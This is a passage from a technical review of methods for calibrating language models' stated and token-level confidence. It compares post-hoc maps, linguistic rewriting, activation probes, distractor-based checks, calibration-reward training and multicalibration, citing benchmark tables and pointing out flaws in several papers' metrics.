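Platt scaling and isotonic regression each lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations. The exception was the largest Qwen2.5 model on science questions, which started with an ECE of only 0.023. *Wired for Overconfidence* reports similar results for two small models. Platt scaling did best in three of the paper's four tests, where the original ECE was above 0.5, and temperature scaling did slightly better in the other, where it was 0.176.

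Isotonic regression also merges confidence levels, which is a drawback here because stated confidence has few to begin with. It reduced the average number of levels from 20 to about five, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept every level. Some of the lost differences were probably noise, but merging leaves an operator with fewer thresholds to choose from.

Calibration still didn't make most of these models safe to use unsupervised. *Provable Limits* also looked for confidence thresholds above which, with 95% statistical confidence, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. With 200 labelled questions per set, it found such a threshold for only three of the 22 combinations, and for none when the limit was 10%. More labelled questions would make such guarantees easier to obtain, but stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right, with AUROCs between 0.47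 and 0.66.

### Correcting extreme overconfidence

Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a much harder problem. The models they tested got most SimpleQA questions wrong but stated high confidence. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each model on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
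| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 |

ECE improved greatly, but a model that never answered would also get a BAS of 0. The correction therefore removed the harm from overconfidence without making the confidence very useful.

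After isotonic regression, the models' stated confidence contained little information about which answers were right, and it scored about the same as a constant forecast. A model that always reports its own accuracy, a, has an expected BAS of a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). Llama 3.3 was right on 19.4% of the questions in the main benchmark, so a constant forecast would score 0.020, compared with 0.024 for its confidence after isotonic regression. The corresponding scores are 0.021 and 0.026 for Grok-3 Mini, and both are 0.004 for Phi-4. These differences are within the margin of error.

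If Llama 3.3's confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, its BAS would have been about 0.19. Even a modest ability to pick out reliable answers would have been visible in the score. For example, the model would have scored about 0.037 if it had given just 5% of its answers a justified confidence of 0.8 and the rest a lower, constant confidence.

The correction is still worth making because it shows that the model is usually wrong on this kind of question. Someone who acted on the original confidences would have accepted many wrong answers.

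It also takes few labelled answers. These are the results for GPT-oss-120B with calibration sets of different sizes.

| Labelled answers | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.239 | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| BAS | −0.072 | −0.016 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Fitting the map on even ten answers removed most of the overconfidence. The set of 100 did worse than the set of 50, presumably because of the questions it contained. Small sets are enough because fitting the map mainly means estimating one number, the model's overall accuracy. If the accuracy is 12%, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Learning which high confidences are more reliable would take many more answers, if the confidences contain that information at all.

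### Putting the corrected confidence back into words

A corrected number doesn't help someone who only reads the answer. If the model wrote "The capital is definitely X" and the corrected confidence is 0.6, the text is still misleading. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the answer so that its wording matches the corrected confidence. Their method, RALC, has four steps.

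1. **Estimate a distribution of confidence.** Readers interpret "probably" differently, so RALC uses a distribution instead of one number. Three small language models each rate three times how confident the answer sounds. RALC then fits a *Beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and its concentration, α + β, is higher when the ratings agree more closely. The distribution can also come from token probabilities or agreement among repeated samples.
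2. **Correct the mean.** Platt scaling, fitted on labelled answers, moves the mean towards the observed accuracy. The concentration stays the same, because labels for right and wrong answers don't show how much readers should agree.
3. **Find matching phrases.** RALC has a list of hedging phrases, each with its own Beta distribution based on ratings by the same three models. It picks the 30 phrases with the closest means, then the five whose whole distributions are closest to the corrected one.
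4. **Rewrite the answer.** Another language model receives the original answer and the five phrases, and rewrites the answer to express the corrected level of confidence.

Yeh and colleagues measure the result partly by its *faithfulness*, which is high if learning whether the answer was right causes little surprise. They update the Beta distribution with the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and measure how far it moves:

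Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(Beta(α + y, β + 1 − y) ‖ Beta(α, β))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and lower values are better. With a mean of 0.8 and a concentration of 10, it is 0.12 for a right answer and 1.80 for a wrong one. With the same mean and a concentration of 1, it is 0.09 for a right answer and 0.90 for a wrong one, so a confident mistake is penalized less if readers would disagree about how confident the text sounds.

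However, this measure isn't a proper score. Suppose that 80% of a group of answers are right and the concentration is 10. Wording with a mean of 0.8 has an average divergence of 0.46, but wording with a mean of 0.7 has a lower, and so better, divergence of 0.38. The measure therefore favours more hedging than the evidence justifies, and an improvement in it means little unless calibration also improves.

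Yeh and colleagues tested five models on three question sets, fitting the map on 30% of each set and testing on the rest. Rewriting the answers reduced both Faithfulness Divergence and a version of ECE adapted to distributions. The table shows the average reductions in that order, comparing the wording of the answers before and after rewriting.

| Source of confidence | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
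|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer | 11%, 38% | 62%, 43% | 61%, 40% |
| Token probability | 10%, 47% | 65%, 51% | 65%, 42% |
| Agreement among samples | 22%, 50% | 66%, 59% | 66%, 45% |

Agreement among samples worked best overall, but it requires many answers to each question (20 in these experiments). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the reductions in divergence varied so much between models that the averages are poor predictors of the reduction for any one model.

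RALC also did better than asking the model to hedge. When the rewriting model received the corrected distribution without any phrases, it preserved the content of the answers equally well, but its wording matched the intended confidence less closely.

The main weakness of this evaluation is that the same models rated both the phrases and the answers rewritten with them. Yeh and colleagues checked these models' ratings against human judgments of confidence, but a test with people reading the rewritten answers would be more convincing.

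### Answers that make many claims

A single confidence score is hard to interpret for a long answer. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the average confidence is 0.95, but the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. An average of 0.75 could describe four claims that are each 75% likely to be right, or three that are certainly right and one that is certainly wrong, so a reader can't tell from the average which claims to check.

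Abbasli and colleagues therefore assign a confidence to each claim. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into statements of at most 15 words, each understandable by itself. Each statement gets a confidence of

α × agreement + (1 − α) × verification

where agreement is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is a stated confidence in the claim for models that return only text, and a token probability for the others. The weight α, unrelated to the parameter of the Beta distribution, is between 0 and 1. Temperature or Platt scaling then corrects the confidence of each claim.

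This takes about six model calls per question instead of one, and 8% to 12% of the claims contained extraction errors. The ECE values were mostly worse than those of a much simpler method, temperature scaling on the token probability of the whole answer.

| Model | TriviaQA, whole answer | TriviaQA, claims | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
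| Mistral 7B | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.412 |

On TriviaQA, the method had a higher ECE than uncorrected confidence for Llama and Mistral, although the paper says its ECE was much lower for every model. For GPT-4o, the method's ECE was only 0.006, but its Brier score was worse than that of temperature scaling (0.208 against 0.165) and its AUROC was lower (0.623 against 0.765).

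That result also didn't use stated confidence, because α was 1 and only agreement counted. On TruthfulQA, α was 0 for GPT-4o, so the ECE of 0.412 came from stated confidence alone. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with an ECE of 0.066 from agreement alone on TruthfulQA and 0.087 from stated confidence alone on TriviaQA. The comparison isn't clean because the question sets differ, but it gives little reason to rely on a model's stated confidence in its own claims.

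TruthfulQA is difficult for this method because a model may state a misconception and then confirm it. Abbasli and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the model or having a second model cross-examine the first. Cross-examination takes about ten calls per question. It lowered GPT-4o's ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.112, but Mistral's was 0.997.

Both datasets consist of short questions, so the experiments provide little evidence about essays or reports, where separate confidences would be most useful. Calibrating the confidence of claims in such texts requires a calibration set of labelled claims from similar texts. One misunderstanding can make many claims in a text wrong, so 100 claims from ten texts provide much less information than 100 claims from 100 texts.

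## What helps when the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones?

After correction, the confidence that models stated on SimpleQA was well calibrated, but it was hardly more useful than a constant. A better calibration map can't fix this, because no map adds information about which answers are right. Improving on this requires a different source of confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones, and you can then fit a map to it. These are the main candidates.

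| Source of the new score | Access needed | Extra computation per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text only | Typically 10 to 50 more answers |
| Resistance to distraction (CaliDist) | Token probabilities or stated confidence | One more call for each option the model rejected |
| Internal activations (ACUTE) | The model's internals | Almost none |
| A second model that reads the answers (Calib-n) | Text only | One pass of a small model, plus answers from any other models it compares |

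All four need some labelled answers, if only for the final calibration.

### Agreement among samples

If you ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia, it might write "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Six of the ten answers mean Canberra, so the semantic confidence is 0.6. Counting identical strings would have given 0.4.

Raising the sampling temperature lowers the agreement between sampled answers, so you can look for the temperature at which agreement matches accuracy. As with temperature scaling on questions with several options, the size of the change depends on the probabilities of the other answers. Tuning the temperature can therefore change how answers to different questions rank, which can help the score separate right answers from wrong ones.

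Lamb and colleagues found that the fixed temperatures used in most earlier work gave semantic confidence that was badly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. On question answering, tuning a single temperature for all tokens consistently improved both calibration and separation, and it worked better than more flexible corrections of the token probabilities. The answer shown to the user can come from a separate run at the usual temperature, so tuning needn't make that answer worse.

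Sampling helps little when the model almost always gives the same answer. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, drew 15 samples per question from Qwen3 8B on four classification and multiple-choice tasks. Simple agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than chance, while the probability of the answer token had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.70.

### Resistance to distraction

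CaliDist deliberately tries to change the model's answer instead of relying on random variation. It is designed for questions with a fixed set of labels, such as whether one sentence contradicts another.

1. Ask the question normally, and record the answer and its confidence p.
2. For each label the model didn't choose, ask again with a *distractor* that favours that label. It may be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims the answer is…"), a question ("Do you think the answer could be…?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the text that the model has to classify.
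3. Measure how often the answer changes and how far the confidence moves.
4. Combine these into a reliability score, and use it to scale down p.

With k distractors, the formulas are

μ = (1/k) × sum of the confidences in the answers that changed

δ = |p − average confidence under distraction|

λ = (1 − μ)/(δ + ε), rescaled to run from 0 to 10

new confidence = p × σ(β(λ − α))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. A search over possible values picks the α and β with the lowest Brier score on about 200 labelled examples.

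Suppose a model answers "contradiction" with confidence 0.95. Under one distractor it keeps this answer but its confidence falls to 0.90, and under the other it switches to "neutral" with confidence 0.80. Then μ is 0.40, δ is 0.10, and λ is 6 before rescaling. If it had kept its answer with confidence 0.93 under both distractors, μ would be 0, δ would be 0.02, and λ would be 50.

The formula has a weakness, because δ uses the confidence in whatever answer the model gives. If both distractors changed the answer and the new confidence was 0.949 each time, λ would be 51, so the model would look as reliable as if it had kept its original answer. If the confidence doesn't change at all, λ can reach the billions, and rescaling then pushes nearly all the other scores towards 0. This is a particular risk with stated confidence, because it takes so few values. It may be why Qwen3's ECE with stated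 confidence was exactly the same for all three kinds of distractor on one of the tasks.

Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist reduced average ECE from 23% to 7% across six models and seven tasks. They tested the two commercial models on only three of the tasks. The table shows average ECE for four of the models, with a range covering the three kinds of distractor.

| Model | Token probability, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
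|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.152 | 0.041–0.045 | 0.180 | 0.095–0.100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.263 | 0.038–0.052 | 0.148 | 0.063–0.080 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.206 | 0.028–0.041 | 0.119 | 0.109–0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 | 0.043–0.051 | 0.127 | 0.123–0.130 |

The gains are large with token probabilities, but with stated confidence they almost disappear for the two commercial models. A method like this would be most useful for services that return only text, since they don't provide token probabilities.

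Much of the fall in ECE probably has little to do with distraction. On a set of scientific sentence pairs, Qwen3 gave practically every answer a confidence of 1 and was right about 61% of the time. Always reporting 0.61 would have given a Brier score of 0.237. CaliDist lowered the Brier score from 0.386 to between 0.226 and 0.234, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from lowering every confidence by the same amount. Isotonic regression with the same 200 labelled examples came close to CaliDist on one of the two tasks where Jawad and Caragea compared them. For Llama, its ECE was 0.033 and CaliDist's was 0.028.

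But distraction does add some information. Qwen3's AUROC rose on all four tasks for which the paper reports it, for example from 0.61 to 0.71 on sorting questions by topic and from 0.70 to 0.78 on common-sense questions. This moderate improvement takes two to nine extra calls. CaliDist can only lower confidence, so it won't help an underconfident model.

### Reading the activations

A predictor that uses the model's activations takes less computation to run. The ACUTE method of Subramani and colleagues averages one layer's activations over all the tokens of an answer into a single list of numbers. A *random forest* of 500 simple decision trees then learns from labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right. Other versions compress each layer's activations to 10 or 20 numbers and use all the layers together. The predictor also uses the model's own probability for its answer.

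The table shows averages for six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. AUC-EURO is the decision score, and higher is better. The middle correction is *kernel regression*, which maps each probability to the accuracy of answers with similar probabilities.

| Task | Uncorrected: smooth ECE, AUC-EURO | Kernel regression | ACUTE, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.17, 0.72 | 0.07, 0.79 | 0.07, 0.83 |
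| Calling software tools | 0.22, 0.53 | 0.02, 0.78 | 0.07, 0.87 |
| Summarizing papers | 0.15, 0.66 | 0.08, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.77 |

The activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. They added almost nothing on the third, perhaps because the labels were crude. A summary counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, and that overlap is only loosely related to the summary's quality.

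On tool calling with Gemma 3 12B, most versions of ACUTE did better with 25 labelled examples than kernel regression did with 1,000. With a larger model that took almost 16 seconds to write an answer, ACUTE's prediction took 0.00007 seconds. The main obstacle to using ACUTE is that commercial services rarely expose activations.

ACUTE had a higher calibration error on tool calling than the simple correction, but this is easy to fix. When Subramani and colleagues applied Platt scaling, beta calibration or isotonic regression to ACUTE's predictions, calibration error generally fell without any loss of AUC-EURO, although isotonic regression did slightly worse than no correction for one version. In general, it is better to find the more informative score first and then calibrate it.

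### A second model that reads the answers

If you can't see the activations, you can train a second model to predict from the text whether an answer is right. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influences on LLM Calibration* with BERT, a small, old language model, giving it the question and the answer. The Calib-1 version uses one model's answers, while Calib-n uses answers from several models together, so it can learn that disagreement between them suggests an answer may be wrong.

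The experiments covered 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, four sets of factual questions and four styles of prompt. Three of the question sets provided 2,000 training questions each. No method was best in every case, so the researchers counted how often each came first.

Calib-n won more often than the models' own probabilities or stated confidence, but a version of Calib-1 was the overall winner, so reading other models' answers wasn't reliably worth the computation needed to generate them. Counts of wins don't show how large the differences were. The small predictors stayed about equally well calibrated whether a model got most questions right or most wrong, while token probabilities and stated confidence became much worse calibrated as accuracy fell.

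The winning version used *focal loss*, which gives extra weight to examples that the predictor gets badly wrong. If q is the probability it gave to what actually happened, the loss is proportional to

(1 − q)² × (−ln q)

Focal loss isn't a proper score. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a prediction of about 0.63 minimizes the expected focal loss. The loss therefore pulls predictions towards the middle, which can help when a predictor has overfitted to a few thousand examples, but the resulting number still needs checking.

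Platt scaling didn't consistently improve Calib-n, but Xia and colleagues applied it to the probabilities instead of their log-odds. That version made many decent classifiers worse in the CalArena benchmark.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

All these methods leave the language model as it is. The alternative is to train it to state better confidence. In 2025, Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which a model reasons, answers and states a confidence c. Its reward is

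R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. A right answer earns 1 at confidence 1 and 0.84 at confidence 0.6. A wrong one loses 1 at confidence 1, loses 0.36 at 0.6 and loses nothing at 0.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

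Not every proper score has this second property. If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would earn 0. The model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of success was below about 65%.

Wang and colleagues, who had found that reasoning models rarely state low confidence, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems using RLCR and four similar methods. They tested each resulting model on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual. Each entry below is an average over eight sets.

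| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.344 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

RLCR kept the gain in accuracy and greatly improved calibration in mathematics. AUROC stayed flat during RLCR training, but in these final tests it was well above that of the untrained model, an improvement a post-hoc map couldn't have made.

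On the other questions, RLCR was much less useful. Its Brier score was 0.311. Always using each question set's accuracy as the confidence would have given a better average score, below 0.25. After training, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it was still far too high overall.

The main obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards any one confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.3, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 on 99% of attempts and 0.3 on the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

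One remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. It learns confidence from all of these answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Starting from CalibSFT improved ECE, AUROC and Brier score for all five reinforcement learning methods, on both kinds of question.

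### Is training better than a map?

Most papers on calibration training compare the trained model with an untrained one, or with one trained only for accuracy. Training for accuracy and fitting a calibration map afterwards takes less compute. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration training with this alternative in an appendix.

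One study tested Qwen3 models that reason first and then write one token as their decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". It used the probability of that token as the model's confidence. Before training, between 95% and almost 100% of sampled responses had a decision probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong, so reinforcement learning had few responses with moderate confidence to reward.

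To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different decision on another question. The model switched to the new decision at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The probability of the final token therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a decision, and is weak evidence of whether that decision is right.

Their training method adds a separate loss for the decision token. The target is 1 for a right decision and an even spread of probability over all K options for a wrong one. This loss isn't a proper score either. A model with accuracy a that met these targets exactly would have an average confidence of a + (1 − a)/K, so it would still be overconfident by (1 − a)/K. With two options and an accuracy of 89%, that is about 0.055, which is much of the ECE that remained.

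The table shows ECE for content moderation. The researchers fitted isotonic regression on part of the OpenAI Moderation data, which also supplied the training examples, and tested it on the rest and on XSTest, a different set of prompts.

| Model | Test set | Ordinary training | Ordinary + isotonic | Calibration-aware training | Calibration-aware + isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | OpenAI | 0.122 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.034 |
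| Qwen3 4B | OpenAI | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3 8B | OpenAI | 0.107 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | XSTest | 0.202 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 4B | XSTest | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3 8B | XSTest | 0.135 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.035 |

Isotonic regression after ordinary training beat calibration-aware training alone in five of the six rows, although the paper describes the improvements from calibration-aware training as larger and more consistent. Combining the two methods was best in five rows. Platt scaling did less well. For the largest model after ordinary training, it left the ECE on the OpenAI data unchanged.

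The comparison reports only ECE, which doesn't measure how well each method's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and that matters most when choosing between the methods. After ordinary training almost every confidence was close to 1, so a map could easily get a low ECE by giving most decisions roughly the same value. Calibration-aware training spread the confidences out, which may have made them more useful, but the appendix gives no AUROC or Brier score for the corrected versions. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test set to choose the best version of each model, which inflates the results of all the trained models.

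The ambiguity study by Nikas and colleagues helps show which part of a training method is responsible for its effect. They found each steering direction by averaging the difference in activations between ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites of them. Their fine-tuning method, DART, penalizes changes to the activations outside a few such directions, and weights the penalty more heavily on questions the model already gets right. As a control, they ran DART with random directions. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous.

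| Method | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO | Overlap with the reference answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Steering left most of the calibration error in place and made the answers worse. Nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning on labelled answers. The ambiguity directions lowered the calibration error a little further, but AUC-EURO was almost the same without them. Even a score of 0.778 is modest, since a model that is right half the time can score 0.75 by always reporting a confidence of 0.5.

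A calibration map is a sensible first step when the scores already rank answers well and only their scale is wrong. Training is more attractive if the model is going to be fine-tuned for the task anyway, or if its confidence hardly varies and its activations aren't available when it runs. Training requires access to the weights and usually hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, and a map will probably still improve the result.

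### Does training give a model self-knowledge?

A model trained in this way may not have learned to recognize what it doesn't know. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such models learn. They fine-tuned ten fairly small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

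Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation for a probe on their activations was 0.73. This looks like self-knowledge, but a model could achieve much of it by predicting how consistent its answers are. The researchers measured consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln(M), with H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

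For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with the probability of the right option (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was weaker with consistency (0.84) than with the probability of the right option (0.99).

The arithmetic test questions were much more similar to the training questions than the medical test questions were. To see whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence also tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

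Early in training, the models seem to have learned to estimate how firmly they favour one option, which they can do on any question. Later, they seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which helps only with similar questions. The evidence comes from small models recalling facts, and models that reason at length may have other ways to detect mistakes.

Consistency is a useful guide when a model's consistent answers are usually right, but it can't detect errors the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. The model has a 97% chance of answering correctly if the favoured option is right and a 1% chance if it is wrong. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases, because the formula depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which option they favour.

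No correction map can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same consistency score. If 85% of the answers with 97% consistency are right, a perfect correction gives all of them a confidence of 0.85, including the wrong ones. Drawing more samples doesn't help either, since about 97 in every 100 will agree whether the answer is right or wrong. CaliDist may also miss these errors, because distractors may affect a consistent wrong answer as little as a right one.

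Li, He and colleagues call these cases "stably wrong" in *From Sampling to Cognition*. They trained models to state a confidence based on ten samples, using a target that combines the share of right answers with the variety of the wrong ones. The target is 0.25 if all ten samples give the same wrong answer and 0 if they give ten different wrong answers. It therefore reflects how consistently the model answers, and it assigns more confidence to repeated errors than to scattered ones, which is the opposite of what a user needs.

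It still worked better in their tests than training on the share of right samples alone. On trivia and common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.075, against 0.102 with the simpler target, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.64, against 0.61. This may be because a model can learn to report its own consistency more easily than its accuracy, as the results of Yax and colleagues suggest.

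Catching a stubborn error takes information from outside the model's own answers, such as labelled questions very similar to the new one, a document to check the answer against, or a second model. A second model helps only if it doesn't share the mistake, and models trained on much the same text may well share it.

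## Does a correction survive a change of task, and can it be refitted without labelled answers?

A post-hoc correction depends on the questions in its calibration set. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of trivia and mathematics questions, always with a confidence of 0.8. It gets all the trivia right but only 60% of the mathematics. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0, and a correction fitted on all the answers together would change nothing. But its confidence is 20 points too low for trivia and 20 points too high for mathematics.

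If mathematics then grows to 90% of the questions, accuracy falls to 64% and the model is overconfident by 16 points, although it answers each kind of question as well as before. If m is the share of mathematics, then

average overconfidence = 0.8 − (1 − 0.4m) = 0.4m − 0.2

which is zero only when m is one half.

A *distribution shift*, a difference between the calibration data and the data in use, can also introduce a new task, not just a new mix of familiar questions. On the new task, answers with a confidence of 0.8 might be right 30% of the time, and nobody could work that out from the trivia and mathematics results.

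### How well corrections transfer

Researchers first documented the problem in image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on normal images and found that calibration worsened as they made the test images blurrier or noisier. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks preserved calibration better than temperature scaling did. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer architectures, especially those without convolutions (filters that scan small patches of an image), were better calibrated and lost less of their calibration when the test images differed from the training images.

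Even with better architectures, a fitted temperature doesn't work equally well on all data. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on familiar data corrected only part of the calibration error on unfamiliar data. They got better results by using labelled data from several domains to predict a temperature for each input. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) cites their work to argue that each dataset needs its own temperature.

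The same is true of language models. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on each of four sets of factual questions and tested it on the others. ECE averaged about 0.06 when the temperature was fitted on the same set it was tested on, and was on average 0.089 higher when it was fitted on a different one. Without any correction ECE averaged 0.38, so a temperature from another set was still far better than none. All four sets contain short factual questions, on which this model was heavily overconfident, so the corrections were all in the same direction, towards lower confidence.

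A borrowed correction can also do harm. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, applied isotonic regression to the token probabilities of nine reasoning models. On mathematics problems from the same set as the calibration questions, the average ECE fell from 0.102 to 0.045. When they fitted the map on one mathematics set and used it on another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected probabilities. Moving between groups of languages was less damaging, with an ECE of 0.081 after correction and 0.135 before. (They fitted these maps to agreement between answers instead of to labels, but a labelled map can fail in the same way.)

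Even data for the same task may not match closely enough. Lin and colleagues tested 14 models on three code-revision tasks: fixing bugs, fixing security weaknesses and carrying out reviewers' comments. They fitted Platt scaling separately for each task. The best raw confidence score was generally the lowest probability of any token in the revised code. Most tokens in a revision are easy to predict, so an average over all of them hides the few uncertain edits. The table shows the ECE after Platt scaling, counting an answer as right only if it matches the reference code exactly.

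| Model | Fixing bugs | Reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The calibration data probably explain much of this difference. For bugs, the calibration and test examples came from one benchmark. For reviewers' comments, they came from different collections, and the researchers had also used a language model to rewrite the test examples so that the tested models wouldn't recognize them.

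### Calibrating groups separately

If you know each question's kind, you can fit a separate map for each kind. In the opening example, these maps would give trivia answers a confidence of 1 and mathematics answers 0.6. Confidence would then be calibrated in both groups under any mix, and the Brier score for the original mix would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.81, because these maps use the subject of the question as well as the original confidence.

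The groups don't have to be known in advance. Lin and colleagues let an algorithm find them, in a method they call local Platt scaling:

1. Represent each problem and its proposed revision as a list of 20 numbers that captures their content, and add the raw confidence.
2. Sort the labelled examples into clusters of similar cases. The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes from 50 to 150.
3. Fit Platt scaling separately in each cluster.
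4. For a new revision, find the most similar labelled example and use the map for its cluster. If that example belongs to no cluster, use the map for the whole task or leave the confidence alone.

Local Platt scaling did better than a single map, with a larger gain on reviewers' comments than on the other two tasks. The researchers report results for the clustering settings that gave the best calibration, which may overstate the method's benefit.

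Separate maps become awkward when groups overlap. A trivia question in Marathi belongs to one group by subject and another by language, and the two maps may give it different confidences. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires one confidence that is calibrated within every group on a chosen list:

P(correct | confidence = p and the question is in G) = p, for every group G on the list and every p

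The basic algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level at which accuracy differs from confidence by more than some tolerance. It shifts those confidences by the difference, d, then searches again. Each shift lowers the average Brier penalty of the affected answers by d², so the total keeps falling and the process has to stop. A shift that helps one group may worsen the calibration of another, but the algorithm will correct that later.

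Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups specified in advance. Suppose a model always reports a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 90% of English trivia, 70% of Marathi trivia, 70% of English mathematics and 90% of Marathi mathematics, with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 80% within each subject and each language, so it is multicalibrated for those four groups, but its confidence is still off by 10 points for every combination of subject and language.

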